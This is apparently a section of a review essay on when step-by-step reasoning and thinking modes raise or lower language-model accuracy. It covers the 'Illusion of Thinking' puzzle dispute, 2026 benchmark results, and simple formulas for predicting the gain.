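The weaker model does best with six steps and the stronger one with three. This matches earlier work, described in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), in which the best length became shorter as models became more capable. That paper's preferred explanation is different, that long traces overload the model's attention. Under either explanation, accuracy would rise and then fall as steps are added.

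The invented model also assumes that slips go uncorrected. If a language model can check its work, extra tokens can lower the risk of error, and the best length may be much longer. A curve drawn across different traces also has the problem described above. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites a finding that wrong responses on difficult tests used 225% more tokens than right ones, but this doesn't mean that shorter traces would have been right.

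Some researchers look for the point where a trace first reaches the correct answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses the term "harmful overthinking" for reasoning that continues past that point and ends in a wrong answer. Such cases exist, but only someone who already knows the correct answer can find that point.

On questions that mainly need knowledge, accuracy may never rise much with longer reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that more reasoning left accuracy on these questions flat or lowered it. We would expect this if the model either has the fact or doesn't, although written steps can sometimes help it recall a fact it has stored.

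### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) that reasoning models fail completely once problems become complex enough. They tested models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

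Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with its ordinary V3 model. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did about as well or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, thinking helped. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left, and giving them the solution procedure did not help. The researchers took this as a sign of a fundamental limit.

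The models without thinking still had to write out every move, and a list of moves is itself a trace. The study therefore compares longer traces with shorter ones, and its result on small puzzles doesn't show that direct answers are better.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the failures came from the design of the tests. One decisive objection is that the study included unsolvable versions of the River Crossing puzzle and counted them as failures. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a boat without breaking rules about who may be together. With a boat for three, it has no solution for six or more pairs.

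Lawsen's argument about length is weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks would take some 82,000 tokens, more than the models' limit of 64,000. But the models began to fail at around eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550. Lawsen suggests that models stopped early by choice, and quotes one that stopped to keep its answer short. In a few trials, models also wrote programs that would solve the puzzle for 15 disks. This shows that they can write out the procedure, which is in many textbooks, but not that they can carry it out for 32,767 moves.

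Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both points on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, so answer length could not be the obstacle. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

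On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, the same model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which took up to 200 moves. It had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat that holds three. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of the relative difficulty of different puzzles, or even of versions of the same puzzle.

The River Crossing collapse was largely a mistake in the test, while the Tower of Hanoi collapse seems to have been real for models of early 2025. The Tower of Hanoi collapse doesn't establish a fundamental limit, because models with lower error rates would collapse only on larger puzzles. A model that makes an unrepaired error on 1% of moves will complete 255 moves only 8% of the time. GPT-5, released later that year, had an error rate far below 1% in the running-sum test. The overall pattern probably still holds, with extra reasoning adding little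 when a model is already right without it, most when the problem is moderately hard, and nothing when the model fails either way.

### Step prompts and thinking modes in 2026

Asking for steps can add little if a model writes them anyway. Ariel and colleagues give a simple estimate:

gain from asking for steps ≈ (1 − w) × gain over a forced direct answer

Here w is the share of questions on which the model writes a long reply even when asked for the answer alone. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, w was 0.79 and the gain over forced answers was 16.0 points, so the estimate is 3.4 points, compared with a measured gain of 2.7. For a model that always writes a trace, w is 1 and the estimate is zero, but this is an extrapolation because Qwen4-Max had its reasoning mode off. The estimate failed on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages in the prompt, but steps hardly helped there.

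For reasoning models, a more useful test is to switch the thinking mode on and off. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* did this on 1,037 questions from past law school admission tests. Thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5. Claude gained 3.9 points on logical reasoning questions but only 0.2 on reading comprehension. The old division between subjects was still visible but much smaller, because these models already answered most questions correctly without thinking.

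Steps also still lower accuracy in some cases. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, such as recognizing a palindrome. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with thinking off and 81.9% with it on, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. These are symbolic tasks, so a gain would be expected from the 2024 survey, but the models could already do them almost perfectly. *SyntaxBench* suggests that long traces introduce variation in surface format, in which case part of the loss may come from how the model writes its answer.

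*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models did better than ordinary models on four of six tests. On puzzles where calculation helps, they recovered from detected failures two to three times as often. Ordinary models did better on LogiQA2, which the paper attributes to the test favoring pattern recognition. LogiQA2 is nominally a logic test, so the name of a subject is not enough to predict whether steps will help.

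Results on everyday reasoning are similarly uneven. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped on questions where a speaker's words shouldn't be taken literally, but hurt on some trick questions where the first intuition was right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examined questions about what people believe about one another's beliefs. More reasoning effort made no significant difference on two simpler tests, but the paper links harm from long reasoning to the more complex questions.

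The clearest loss among these 2026 results comes from a mid-sized open model. It is harder to know how far the harms extend to flagship models, because users can no longer switch off reasoning in several of them to compare answers with and without it.

### Predicting the gain in advance

A forecast has to compare the model's chance of being right directly with its chance after writing steps. If a question takes k operations in sequence and the model gets each one right with probability p, a rough estimate is

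expected gain ≈ pᵏ − (direct accuracy on similar questions)

If a model gets each written calculation right 98% of the time, it should get all five calculations in a problem right about 90% of the time (0.98^5). If it answers such problems correctly 18% of the time without steps, as Qwen2.5-32B did on GSM8K problems of four to six calculations, steps should add about 72 percentage points. They should add nothing if the model is already right 90% of the time without them.

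The number of dependent operations is the best single clue to whether steps will help, and one can usually count them from the question. The count matters only if the model can't already do the operations in one pass, so steps may help one model but not another with the same palindrome or word problem. Each operation also has to be easy for the model. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect larger gains when the steps all use the same skill, and argues that noise in the steps matters too. Adding up a long list fits this description well, while a legal question that needs one obscure fact does not.

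It is harder to predict when steps will do harm. Kurtulush expected harm wherever a question was easy enough to answer directly, and was wrong on every model. Liu and colleagues tested three tasks, each chosen for a specific reason to expect harm, and were right in 16 of 17 comparisons. So an easy question alone is a poor warning sign. It is a better sign if the relevant information is hard to put into words, if a simple rule fits most cases but not all, or if the question contains irrelevant material that a model may try to use in a calculation.
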